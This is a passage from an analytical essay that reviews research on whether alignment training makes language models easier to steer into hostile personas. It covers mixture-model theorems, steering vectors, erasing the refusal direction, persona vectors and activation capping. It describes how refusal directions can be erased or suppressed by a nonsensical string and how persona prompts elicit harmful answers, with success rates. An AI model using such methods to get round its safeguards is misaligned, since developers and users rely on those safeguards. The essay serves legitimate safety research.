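The paper's main theorem concerns the average behaviour score, which runs from −1 to +1. Suppose the bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. Then for any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

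The proof considers texts of n sentences drawn from P₋. Their total log-likelihood ratio averages more than nβ, so at least one text must exceed nβ. P₊ gives that text a probability lower than P₋ does by a factor of at least e^(nβ), and the good component's influence on the average score shrinks by the same factor. Choosing n large enough to push that influence below ε gives the formula, in which the log 4 term comes from the bounds used in the proof. With α at 0.2%, β at 1 and ε at 0.1, the guaranteed length is 9.9 sentences. This is longer than the 6.2 sentences for the crossing point because the theorem requires the bad component to take over almost completely.

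The proof shows that this length is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. A much shorter prompt may work, because a user can choose text that carries far more evidence than an average sentence from P₋. But users have no access to P₋, and text that looks hostile to a person may carry less evidence than sentences drawn from it. Comparing the guaranteed lengths for two models therefore doesn't settle which is easier to steer. For example, the guaranteed length could fall from ten sentences to five while the shortest prompt that works stays at two.

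Wolf and colleagues also prove a version for typical text, which is closer to something one could measure. A random text from P₋ succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once its length exceeds both twice the length in Theorem 1 and 4σ²/(β²δ), where σ² limits how fast the variance of the total log-likelihood ratio grows per sentence. With β at 20 and σ² at 50, which are among the paper's estimates, the second length is five sentences for a 90% chance of success (δ = 0.1).

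### When a rarer persona takes less text

Comparing the crossing points before and after tuning gives a simple condition. Tuning lowers the threshold only if

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{tuned}}}{\beta_{\text{base}}}>\frac{\log(1/\alpha_{\text{tuned}})}{\log(1/\alpha_{\text{base}})}$$

The invented values below show that the same rise in β can go with either result.

| Model | Prior weight α | log(1/α) | β | Crossing point |
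|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 sentences |
| Tuned, strong suppression | 1 in 10 trillion | 30 | 10 | 3 sentences |
| Tuned, weaker suppression | 1 in 160,000 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 sentences |

In both tuned models, β is five times the base model's value. Strong suppression multiplies log(1/α) by ten, which outweighs the increase in β, so the model becomes harder to steer. Weaker suppression multiplies log(1/α) by only four, so the model becomes easier to steer, even though its bad component is thousands of times rarer than the base model's. If the Waluigi effect works this way, stronger suppression could remedy it.

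Tuning should raise β because the more reliably polite the good component is, the more strongly a rude sentence points to the bad one. Suppose the bad component writes a rude sentence half the time, and the good component does so 10% of the time before tuning. A rude sentence is then five times as likely under the bad component. Polite sentences count slightly against the bad component, and averaging this evidence over its output gives a β of 0.51. Now suppose tuning reduces the good component's rudeness to 0.1% and changes nothing else. A rude sentence is now 500 times as likely under the bad component, and β rises to 2.76.

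With α held at 5%, preference training lowers the default rate of rude sentences from 12% to 2.6%, but it also lowers the crossing point from 5.8 sentences to 1.1. After a prompt of two rude sentences, the trained model's next sentence is rude 50% of the time, compared with 33% for the base model. Preference training can therefore backfire in the mixture model.

The example assumes that training makes the good component less likely to give rude answers but doesn't change the bad component's weight. That is unlikely, since a rude answer scores badly whichever component produces it. But the weight would have to fall a long way to keep the crossing point from dropping. If training also cut the odds of the bad component by a factor of 55, as in the earlier worked case, the crossing point would be 2.5 sentences, less than half the original 5.8. Keeping it at 5.8 would require a prior weight of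 about one in eight million.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on rudeness being bad. A well-trained assistant rarely talks like a pirate either, so a line of pirate talk should also become stronger evidence of a pirate persona after tuning. If β rises because the default persona has become narrower, it should rise for the pirate as well as for the opposite persona.

Wolf and colleagues argue for a rise in β from a different starting point. They suppose that tuning separates desired from undesired text in the network's internal representations, which makes the model a better classifier of the two. If a sentence was more likely under the wrong component before tuning, and tuning corrects this, that sentence's contribution to the KL divergence goes up. The argument is incomplete, because β averages over all the text the bad component could generate, and tuning could reduce the contribution of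 sentences that were already more likely under the correct component. Wolf and colleagues state the claim as a conjecture.

They suggest that the conjecture may explain why Perez and colleagues found more worrying statements with more RLHF. But it fits that finding poorly, because the conjecture is about behaviour that becomes rarer and easier to bring out. In the mixture model, a behaviour that becomes more common without steering has gained prior weight.

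### System prompts, conversations and named characters

Developers often place fixed instructions before the user's text to keep the model well behaved. In the mixture model, such an aligning prompt is evidence for P₊, and the user has to outweigh it. Wolf and colleagues show that an aligning prompt of m sentences, drawn from the good component, raises the guaranteed length by

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,m+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}}+1$$

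where β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence in a good sentence and δ is again the chance of failure. With their estimates of 1.5 for β′/β and 0.35 for σ/β, and δ at 10%, a ten-sentence aligning prompt adds up to 19.5 sentences. Even a single sentence adds up to 3.6. In their experiment, an aligning prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence, so the guarantee is loose here.

The model's own replies have the same effect in a conversation. Early on, they most likely come from the good component, and each one becomes part of the text the model conditions on next. A refusal therefore makes another refusal more likely. By the same estimates, for every polite sentence from the assistant, the user can need another sentence and a half of hostile text, plus smaller terms. A user who spreads hostile text over many turns may need more of it than one who supplies it all at once.

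Conversely, once a prompt has brought out the bad component, the model stays misaligned unless the rest of the conversation is long compared with that prompt. This result is much milder than the attractor conjecture, which needed a good character who is never rude. Wolf and colleagues assume that no sentence can shift the log-odds by more than a fixed amount, so further conversation can realign the model, and the length required is proportional to that of the prompt that misaligned it.

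Another defence is to sample several answers and keep the one that scores highest on a reward function. With k answers, this adds log(k)/β sentences to the guaranteed length. Sampling a hundred answers adds 4.6 sentences if β is 1, but only about half a sentence if β is 10.

The framework also covers mixtures of many personas. A specific villain can be easier to bring out than general rudeness, even if its prior weight is far lower. If general rudeness has a weight of 5% and a β of 0.5, bringing it out takes about six sentences. A notorious fictional villain with a weight of one in a million and a β of 7 would take two. (The full theorem has extra terms for the number of personas.) This would explain why asking for a character can work better than asking for the behaviour. But the villain's high β comes from pretraining, which has to capture that character well, so the result doesn't depend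 on preference training.

### The experiments on Llama 2

To test whether real models behave like this, Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023 after supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a finished network, so they fine-tuned a copy of the chat model on statements expressing an undesired attitude, from a dataset by Perez and colleagues, and used the copy as a substitute for P₋. They did this for two behaviours, agreeableness and anti-immigration views.

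To estimate β, the researchers used the unmodified chat model as P₊. They had the copy write prompts of various lengths, sampled 64 eight-token continuations from it, and measured how much more likely those continuations were under the copy than under the chat model. For agreeableness, the average log-likelihood ratio stayed above about 20 at every prompt length, so β ≈ 20. The corresponding upper limit β′ was about 30, and σ² was about 50. For anti-immigration views, β was roughly half as large.

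A separate experiment tested the main prediction, that the chat model converges on the bad component as the prompt grows. In theory, the KL divergence from P₋ to the model starts near log(1/α), falls by about β with each sentence, and levels off at zero. The measured divergence fell, and a straight line fitted to the first three sentences gave log(1/α)/β = 3. Wolf and colleagues also took 32 answers after each sentence of ten prompts and classified each answer by hand, using only its first sentence. The chat model lost its good behaviour after about the predicted amount of text.

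This agreement is encouraging, but it supports the mixture model less than it seems to. Both measurements follow the same model as it reads similar text, so if the model starts to imitate that text, the KL divergence falls and the answers turn bad at the same time. Any account in which a model picks up the character of its prompt predicts the same result.

The estimates of α are also hard to believe. Across the two behaviours, log(1/α) was between 18 and 30, so the default rate of the bad component would be between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Ordinary sampling could not check rates this low. The starting divergence equals log(1/α) only if P₋ is a true component of the model and its text is practically impossible under P₊. For a fine-tuned copy, the starting divergence also reflects every other difference between the copy's writing and the original's.

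A deeper problem is that the two experiments used differently formatted versions of the copy, because estimating β required a chat model that stayed well behaved when given the copy's text, and testing convergence required one that did not. If the chat model were a mixture containing the first copy, then with β at 20 it could stay well behaved for five sentences only if α were below e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. So the value of 20 describes two models that remain very different, and it is doubtful that it describes anything inside the chat model. The need for different formats also suggests that the threshold depends heavily on how the text is formatted, as well as on how hostile it is.

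### The fivefold difference

Wolf and colleagues report the result most relevant to preference training in an appendix. They repeated the convergence experiment on the pretrained Llama 2 13B and, for both behaviours, estimated β at 1 to 2 from the slope of the curve, about a fifth of the chat model's value. They appear to be comparing slopes, which puts the chat model at roughly 5 to 10, and not using the separate estimate of 20. They take the difference as a hint that RLHF makes bad behaviour both rarer and more distinguishable.

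The appendix gives neither a log(1/α) nor a crossing point for the pretrained model. The chat model's crossing point is about three sentences. With β between 1 and 2, the pretrained model would need more sentences than that only if its log(1/α) were above about 3 (at β = 1) to 6 (at β = 2). Its bad component would then have a prior weight below about 5% at β = 1, or 0.25% at β = 2.

The answers suggest that the pretrained model took less text to steer. After one sentence, it already gave negative replies, while the chat model still gave only positive ones. Wolf and colleagues describe pretrained models as having "no tendency to resist misalignment". The two half-way points are hard to compare, because the pretrained model's other replies were mostly irrelevant, while the chat model's were positive. Still, the pattern resembles the invented case in which strong suppression outweighs a higher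 β, so the tuned model needs more text to change but changes more abruptly.

The pretrained model's decline was also smoother. This is expected if β is smaller, because the weight of the bad component then rises over several sentences instead of switching within one. However, Wolf and colleagues note that the decline was not necessarily slower, so the answers are less clear evidence than the KL curves of a large difference in gain per sentence.

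Those curves may exaggerate the difference. A β of 20 over eight tokens means that each token is, on average, about twelve times as likely under the fine-tuned copy as under the chat model. Hostile and friendly statements share many words, so an average gap this large probably reflects more than attitude. Chat models tend to concentrate their probability on a few typical phrasings and give very low probability to text in any other style. A base model spreads its probability more widely, so it gives such text a higher probability. The KL divergence from an unusual writer to the model would then be larger for the chat model than for the base model, even if the chat model were no better at distinguishing good from bad.

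A mixture model can rightly use style as evidence if the personas really differ in style. But a hostile persona inside the chat model may well write in the same tidy paragraphs as the friendly one, and then the true β between them is smaller than the estimate. Fine-tuning another copy to write like a harmless but unusual character would help to show how much of the increase in β comes from the trained trait. If β is also five times larger for that character, the trait has little to do with the increase.

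The comparison has other weaknesses. The prompts for the pretrained model were in a different format from those that misaligned the chat model, so both the model and the prompt format changed. Wolf and colleagues also tested no SFT-only version, so we cannot attribute the difference to RLHF. They tested only one pair of models, at one size. Their conference slides list the existence of misaligning prompts and the logarithmic dependence on α among the main findings, but omit the conjecture about RLHF.

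### Does a tuned model behave like a mixture?

Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two components, but the theorem needs a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt and a model that updates between the components exactly as Bayes' rule requires. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, so it is unsurprising that enough evidence for the bad component brings it out.

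To support them, Wolf and colleagues examined the internal representations of earlier LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For 100 behaviours, a simple classifier could tell desired from undesired statements with about 95% accuracy on average. They then tried to derive a mixture of output distributions from this separation. Because the step from representations to probabilities is not linear, the derivation produces terms that involve both the good and the bad part, and Wolf and colleagues assigned all of these to the good component. The separation makes a mixture more plausible, but a network can represent a distinction clearly without using Bayesian inference over it to generate the next sentence.

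The assumption is also easier to defend for a base model than for a tuned one. Pretraining fits the model to whole documents, which rewards learning that hostile text tends to continue as hostile text. RLHF adjusts only the replies. It doesn't train the model to compare how likely the user's words are under a good or a bad author, and the mixture model needs that comparison to set the new weights.

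The guarantee depends on the bad component persisting from one sentence to the next. Suppose that before each sentence the model has a 20% chance of dropping the current component and starting again from its default mixture. Even if the prompt's last sentence certainly came from the bad component, the chance that the next sentence does too is only slightly above 80%. If the chance of a restart is greater than one half and the bad component is rare by default, no prompt, however long, can make that component produce half of the answers, and the guarantee fails. Training on conversations in which the assistant recovers from a slip, as one of Nardo's commenters proposed, might produce something like these restarts. A model that restarts often could have a very high β and still be difficult to steer.

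The explanation may also not involve good and bad personas at all. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) attributes the continuing vulnerability of aligned models to their capacity for in-context learning, which lets them pick up a task from the prompt without any change to their weights. For example, a model that sees a few English sentences with French translations will translate the next one. Millière argues that the same ability lets malicious inputs override the models' training, and that developers cannot remove this weakness without severely damaging the models' usefulness.

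This fits the mathematics, since the proof of Theorem 1 builds on an earlier theory of in-context learning, and Wolf and colleagues compare the pretrained model's behaviour to in-context learning. But it gives no reason to expect preference training to make the model easier to steer. If steering is ordinary in-context learning, a rise in β after tuning would mean that the tuned model learns the undesired behaviour from fewer examples. In later experiments, described below, tuning left this kind of learning unchanged.

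## The claim that a clearer sense of good and bad is easier to invert

The mixture model is about how a language model weighs the text in its prompt. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, reach a similar conclusion from what training does to the network's internal representations. They argue that "more virtuous AI may be more easily made vicious" because alignment training gives a model a clearer sense of good and bad, which helps anyone who wants to turn the model against its developers' values.

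West and Aydin reason that good behaviour often just means the absence of bad behaviour, so a model that learns one has to learn the other. Training sharpens the distinction and separates it from everything else that varies between answers, such as topic and style. Someone who finds the distinction inside the network can then reverse it and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone, which West and Aydin call sign inversion. Nardo also described a character's opposite as a change of sign, but in an argument about how much information it takes to describe a character, whereas West and Aydin mean something one could locate in a network.

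The article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment of its own. West and Aydin ask other researchers to formalise and investigate the claim.

West and Aydin's most concrete version of the argument involves activations, the numbers a network computes between receiving a prompt and giving an answer. A model could answer some questions in a pro-Putin, neutral or anti-Putin way. West and Aydin say that the activations before a pro-Putin answer differ from those before a neutral one by roughly the same amount, whatever the question. Adding this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations makes a neutral answer pro-Putin, and subtracting it makes the answer anti-Putin. They argue that the better aligned a model is, the more accurately the vector captures the difference between good and bad, and the more easily someone can use it to subvert the model.

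West and Aydin make the same argument about users who can only write prompts. They argue that a long enough prompt can amplify whatever bad behaviour remains, but that training this behaviour away also sharpens the distinction between good and bad that the prompt exploits. They cite the mixture result as theoretical and empirical evidence for this dilemma, although Wolf and colleagues only conjectured the link to RLHF. In another version of the argument, a separate model rewrites an aligned model's finished answers to express the opposite values.

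### Steering vectors in two dimensions

The usual way to compute a steering vector is to subtract one average from another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this to study how chat models refuse harmful requests. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after the instruction, and took

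$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each μ is the average over one group. They computed a candidate at every layer of the network and at several positions in the text, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but suppose there were only two, with hostility on the horizontal axis and formality on the vertical. If friendly answers average (0, 2) and hostile answers average (6, 2), the steering vector is (6, 0), and adding it changes hostility but not formality. If the hostile examples were also less formal and averaged (6, 0), the vector would be (6, −2), and adding it would make the answers both more hostile and more casual. West and Aydin expect training to move a model from the second case towards the first.

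Individual answers vary around these averages. West and Aydin illustrate the paradox with a drawing of two models. In the strongly aligned model, the misaligned states form a separate cluster, and adding the steering vector moves other states into it. In the weakly aligned model, the clusters overlap, and adding the vector often fails to do this.

The invented cases below show how large a push each model needs, which the drawing doesn't. They assume that answers are normally distributed around their average and that an answer turns hostile once its state passes the midpoint between the two averages.

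| Clusters | Distance between averages | Spread | Push that turns half the friendly answers | Push that turns 98% | Share turned by the full steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 69% |
| Further apart | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 99.9% |
| Tighter | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 98% |

Moving the clusters apart makes the steering vector more reliable, but only because the vector is six times as long. Making half the answers hostile also takes six times as large a push, so the model has become harder to steer, as measured by the elicitation threshold. The paradox fits the last row better, where the clusters are no further apart but are tighter. Making half the answers hostile then takes the same push as before, and making nearly all of them hostile takes a much smaller one. Preference training could also change the later layers, which turn activations into words, and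 so move the point at which an answer becomes hostile.

Separation does seem to affect steering in real models. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering worked better on datasets whose positive and negative activations were better separated. Steering was still erratic, and it often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. Because the paper compared datasets, its result doesn't show whether tuning a model improves the separation.

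### Can one flip a trained behaviour and leave the rest alone?

Refusal is a useful test of sign inversion because base models do not refuse harmful requests, so the behaviour comes from later training. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the refusal direction from the activations stopped most refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

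Erasing the direction changed little else. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, although accuracy consistently dropped on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This supports West and Aydin's claim that training can leave a behaviour isolated enough to switch off.

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled refusal both in the models they class as aligned by fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi) and in those they class as aligned by preference optimisation (Gemma and Llama), so their result doesn't show that preference training makes refusal easier to remove. With the direction erased and no system prompt, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 75–79% of the requests in a standard test, and three Llama 2 models to 61–80%. With the direction erased and the developers' default system prompts in place, the rates were 78–84% for Qwen and only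 4–23% for Llama 2. If preference training made models easier to subvert, we would expect Llama 2 to give harmful answers more often than Qwen. The two families differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the claim.

Switching off refusal is also different from inverting a model's values. The altered model complied with harmful requests, but in preliminary checks, its answers to harmless ones were almost indistinguishable from the original's. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. Its sense of good and bad would then be intact, but the model would no longer act on it.

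Refusal may not be a single dimension either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal and reports a distinct direction for each, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much.

### Were the directions already there?

The paradox holds only if fine-tuning creates the good–bad dimension or makes it cleaner. But a base model is trained on a great deal of text about both good and bad people, and may already have learned the distinction. Arditi and colleagues tested this for refusal. They took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured its cosine similarity with the activations of the corresponding base model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the base models, as in the chat models, it was high on harmful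 instructions and low on harmless ones. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposes a direction that pretraining had already formed. They did not try steering the base models with this direction.

This suggests a more modest version of the paradox. Training may connect an existing direction to a new behaviour such as refusal, giving an adversary something to switch off. But switching it off mostly undoes the training, and the base model didn't refuse either. The resulting model could still be more dangerous than the base model, because it keeps the ability to follow instructions.

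In a broader comparison, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026, *The Assistant Axis*) had tuned models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the main directions along which the roles differed. They repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, and its three most important directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the tuned version. The two versions' average activations for any single role had a similarity above 0.99, but such averages tend to share a large common component, so the similarities between directions are more informative.

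This is good evidence that tuning preserved the overall arrangement of characters. However, Lu and colleagues fed the base model text that the tuned model had written, so some of the similarity must come from the shared text. The result shows that the base model can distinguish these characters in text it is given, but not how easy it is to make the model write as any of them, or whether tuning made the clusters tighter.

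*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different method to measure particular traits, adapted from the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model answers questions under prompts that call for a trait and under prompts that call for its absence. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the average activation over the answers with the trait, minus the average over the answers without it. The position of a new answer's activations along this vector indicates how strongly the answer expresses the trait.

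The team extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so the directions kept changing, but vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. The network had therefore learned a usable representation of evil long before anyone trained it to be good, much as Wang and colleagues' work on misaligned personas suggested.

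### What each stage of tuning does

Even if tuning doesn't create these directions, it might make them more effective. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who include West himself, provide the closest thing to a test. They took vectors from the base model and applied them to the base model and to the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The push was

$$h\leftarrow h+c\,m\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

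where h is the activation, v is the persona vector and m is the typical size of the steered model's activations. They kept c fixed for each trait, so every version received a push of the same relative size.

After SFT, the impoliteness vector was less effective than in the base model, while the other vectors were more effective. The evil and sycophancy vectors became less effective during DPO, and the last training stage changed little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that training suppresses personas mainly during DPO, which is the opposite of what the activation version of the paradox would predict.

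They attribute the apparent rise at SFT to vectors being easier to extract from tuned models. This is puzzling because the vectors in this comparison came from the base model. The prompt format may matter more, since they tested the tuned models in a chat format and the base model in a different one. The SFT and DPO models shared a format, so comparing them is cleaner and isolates the preference stage. If a larger push always produces more of the trait, the DPO model would need a larger push along the same vector to match the SFT model's score for evil.

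This evidence is incomplete because an adversary would use the best vector for the model being attacked. A vector from the base model may fit the DPO version poorly, and that mismatch could explain part of the drop in steering effect. Tuning also suppressed steering less overall in Apertus-8B, another open model. The exception was evil, where vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the tuned version.

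In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) avoided the mismatch by training a new steering adapter for each model. An adapter, a small adjustable change to the network's weights, can do more than a fixed vector. Clark scored how well each adapter shifted a model's answers to moral dilemmas about honesty without changing unrelated answers. The base OLMo-3 model scored 0.0. The ordinary assistant branch scored 1.8 after SFT, 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end of training. The reasoning branch scored 4.2, 1.2 and 6.4 at the same stages.

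Both branches became less steerable at the DPO stage, in line with the persona-vector results. But Clark's scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds, so these differences could easily be due to chance. So could the rise from the base model to SFT, which on its own would support the paradox.

Clark also found that a model can resist prompts without resisting internal steering. Asking the OLMo-3 reasoning model to be honest had the same effect on its answers as asking it to be dishonest, but the adapter could move the answers in either direction. Training might therefore protect a model against one method but not the other, so evidence about activations doesn't settle the prompt version of the paradox.

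*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) maps many traits in two open models and reports a finding that seems to favour West and Aydin. The models' default behaviour followed the norms that training had aimed for, and steering mostly amplified departures from those norms, including sarcasm, impoliteness and sycophancy. This is partly a ceiling effect, because a trait that a model already shows strongly has little room to increase. The study also didn't compare the models with their untuned versions. In one model, the researchers couldn't extract a vector for evil because the model would not produce the examples they needed.

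None of these studies measured how much steering it takes to put a model into an undesired persona before and after preference training. The paradox depends on that difference, and the available results only suggest that more steering is needed after preference training, at least for the evil persona in OLMo-3.

### What lies opposite the assistant

The work on roles gives some reason to doubt sign inversion's assumption that the opposite of the trained character is a bad one. In all three models that Lu and colleagues studied, the main direction of variation ran from characters like the default assistant, such as reviewers and consultants, to characters like bards and ghosts. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Marks and colleagues cited this axis in support of the persona selection model.

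Steering a model slightly away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt the character its prompt described. A model asked to act as an economist might claim to have been born in São Paulo instead of identifying itself as a language model. Steering further often produced mystical or theatrical prose. When the prompt asked for a harmful persona, steering towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers, but steering away from it increased them only slightly.

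Distance from the assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers to a follow-up question. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. So the best-isolated dimension in these models seems to separate the assistant from all other personas. Reversing that dimension does not specify a villain, so an adversary who wants one has to specify it another way.

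Base models seem to have this direction already. When Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant end, the models more often wrote as therapists or consultants, a result that Marks and colleagues also cited. The assistant's identity as an AI seems to develop after pretraining.

### Who can use the directions

Adding a vector to a model's activations requires access to the network itself. West and Aydin acknowledge that users of the most popular commercial models don't have this access. Anyone can get it for an open model, but they can then also fine-tune the model. Arditi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on harmful examples removed its refusals as completely as erasing the refusal direction did, so a slightly cleaner direction adds little for someone who has the weights.

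Users can still influence activations through text. Arditi and colleagues found that one nonsensical string strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. Persona prompts also moved models along the Assistant Axis. With the persona prompts that Lu and colleagues tested, models gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of question without them. These rates are for tuned models only, so we can't tell whether tuning raised or lowered them.

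Developers do have access to the activations, and the same directions can help them. They can use persona vectors to monitor a model during fine-tuning, to filter its training data and, as described in the next section, to steer it during training. Lu and colleagues tested a method for use at run time called activation capping. It leaves the model alone while its activations stay near the assistant's usual range and corrects them when they drift too far:

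$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, the formula moves an activation at 4 up by 6 and leaves one at 12 unchanged. Capping activations at several layers at once in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60%. Overall performance did not fall on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

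Capping also helped in long conversations, where models sometimes drifted away from the assistant persona without a deliberate attack. They drifted mostly when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its nature. The content of the latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well but barely predicted the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. This dependence resembles the restarts that weaken the mixture model's guarantee, although each simulated user was also reacting to the earlier conversation.

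In one case, Qwen played a broker who helps with insider trading. It answered several unethical requests, but a series of practical questions brought its activations back to the assistant's range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the trials. Here the model moved back toward its default persona, whereas Nardo had expected conversations to get stuck in the bad character.

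## The claim that strengthening one persona must strengthen its opponent

The arguments so far assume that the network already contains a hostile persona and that training makes it easier to find. Lee, Kondor and Ngo make a stronger claim in their 2026 conference paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They set out to prove that raising the weight of a good persona can force up the weight of an opposed one, which would turn Nardo's informal idea into a theorem. They also argue that developers can reduce bad behaviour more by bringing out the bad persona and then suppressing it than by only reinforcing the good one.

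### Multiplying personas instead of mixing them

In the mixture model, a single component writes each text from start to finish. Lee, Kondor and Ngo instead let every component influence every word. Each persona is a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens, and the model's output is

$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}$$

The pooling weights wᵢ (β in the paper) are at least zero and sum to one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is called logarithmic pooling because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities.

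Suppose a hostile component produces insults in half of its answers, a polite one in 1 of every 10,000, and the two have equal weight. The mixture produces insults in 25% of answers, but the pool in only 1%. If any component with positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, the pool does too.

Pooling reasonably describes a network's last step, which computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. If each score is a sum of several contributions, the output is a logarithmic pool. The exact optimum of preference training has a similar form, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward.

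One cannot tell from a model's output which personas went into the product. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of distinct components. A claim about how a persona's weight changes therefore depends on which split one chooses.

### What Theorem 19 says

The theorem describes each persona by its log profile,

$$v_i(o)=\log P_i(o)-\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i]$$

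which is positive for outcomes the persona favours more than it does on average. The inner product of two profiles, ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, is the average of vᵢ(o)vⱼ(o) over the model's own outputs. It is negative when two personas tend to favour different outcomes, and the theorem calls such personas anti-aligned. The size of a profile, ‖v‖, is the square root of its inner product with itself.

Let H be the good persona, or luigi, and let training raise its weight by δ. Suppose that the change in the model's log-probabilities, log(P′/P), has a size of at most ε. Then

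$$\sum_{i\ \text{opposed}}(\Delta w_i)^+\,|\langle v_i,v_H\rangle|\;\ge\;\delta\|v_H\|^2-\varepsilon\|v_H\|-\sum_{j\ \text{not opposed}}(\Delta w_j)^-\,\langle v_j,v_H\rangle$$

where (Δw)⁺ is the amount by which a weight rises, (Δw)⁻ is the amount by which it falls, and each is zero otherwise. The printed theorem also has a remainder term for the error in a first-order approximation. That error is the same for every outcome, and the luigi's profile averages zero, so the term drops out of the calculation.

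On its own, the luigi's extra weight would move the model by δ‖v_H‖. If the model moves less than that, either a persona similar to the luigi has lost weight or an opposed one has gained it, cancelling part of the movement.

Suppose δ = 0.1 and ‖v_H‖ = 2, and one opposed persona has an inner product of −1 with the luigi. Suppose also that the extra weight comes from a neutral component, whose inner product with the luigi is zero. If ε = 0.05, the opposed weight must rise by at least 0.1 × 4 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, three times as much as the luigi's. The bound falls to zero at ε = 0.2, so at ε = 0.3 the theorem does not require the opposed weight to rise.

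The invented components below fit these numbers almost exactly, with polite and rude answers as the only outcomes.

| Component | Polite answers | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | 99.3% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Opponent | 22% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Neutral | 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The pool gives polite answers 80% of the time before the change and 82% afterwards, so the model can give slightly more polite answers even when the opponent's weight quadruples.

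The extra weight could still matter to a user who can remove the luigi from the pool. If a prompt did this and kept the other two in the same proportion to each other, the model would be polite 46% of the time before the change and only 30% afterwards, which would be a real Waluigi effect. But the theory describes a single step in a fixed context and has no rule for how a prompt changes the weights, so we can't use it to determine whether any prompt does this.

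The same change in behaviour is possible without strengthening the opponent. Moving 0.025 of weight from the neutral component to the luigi also takes the model from 80% to 82% polite, and the opponent's weight stays at 0.1. Under the theorem, the opponent's weight must rise only if the luigi's weight rises by more than the change in behaviour requires. The theory doesn't explain why training would raise the luigi's weight that much, and I think this is the biggest gap in the argument.

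### A special case that cannot occur

Lee, Kondor and Ngo also give a simpler version of the theorem, for a model with exactly one opposed component, in which no other component loses weight. They conclude that the opponent's weight must rise whenever ε is small enough. But the weight changes must sum to zero, so if the luigi gains 0.1 and only the opponent can lose weight, the opponent must lose at least 0.1.

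The paper does not mention this conflict, and the proof in its appendix never uses the requirement that the changes sum to zero. Under the conditions as printed, no update keeps ε below δ‖v_H‖. Letting neutral components lose weight, as in the case above, fixes this. The general inequality already allows them to, so the error does not affect that inequality.

Under the general inequality, a decrease in similar personas can also offset the luigi's increase. Suppose the luigi's extra 0.1 comes from another helpful persona, whose inner product with the luigi is 3. With ε at 0.05, the bound is then 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0, and no opponent has to gain. Training could easily strengthen one helpful persona while weakening another.

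### Does preference training keep the change small enough?

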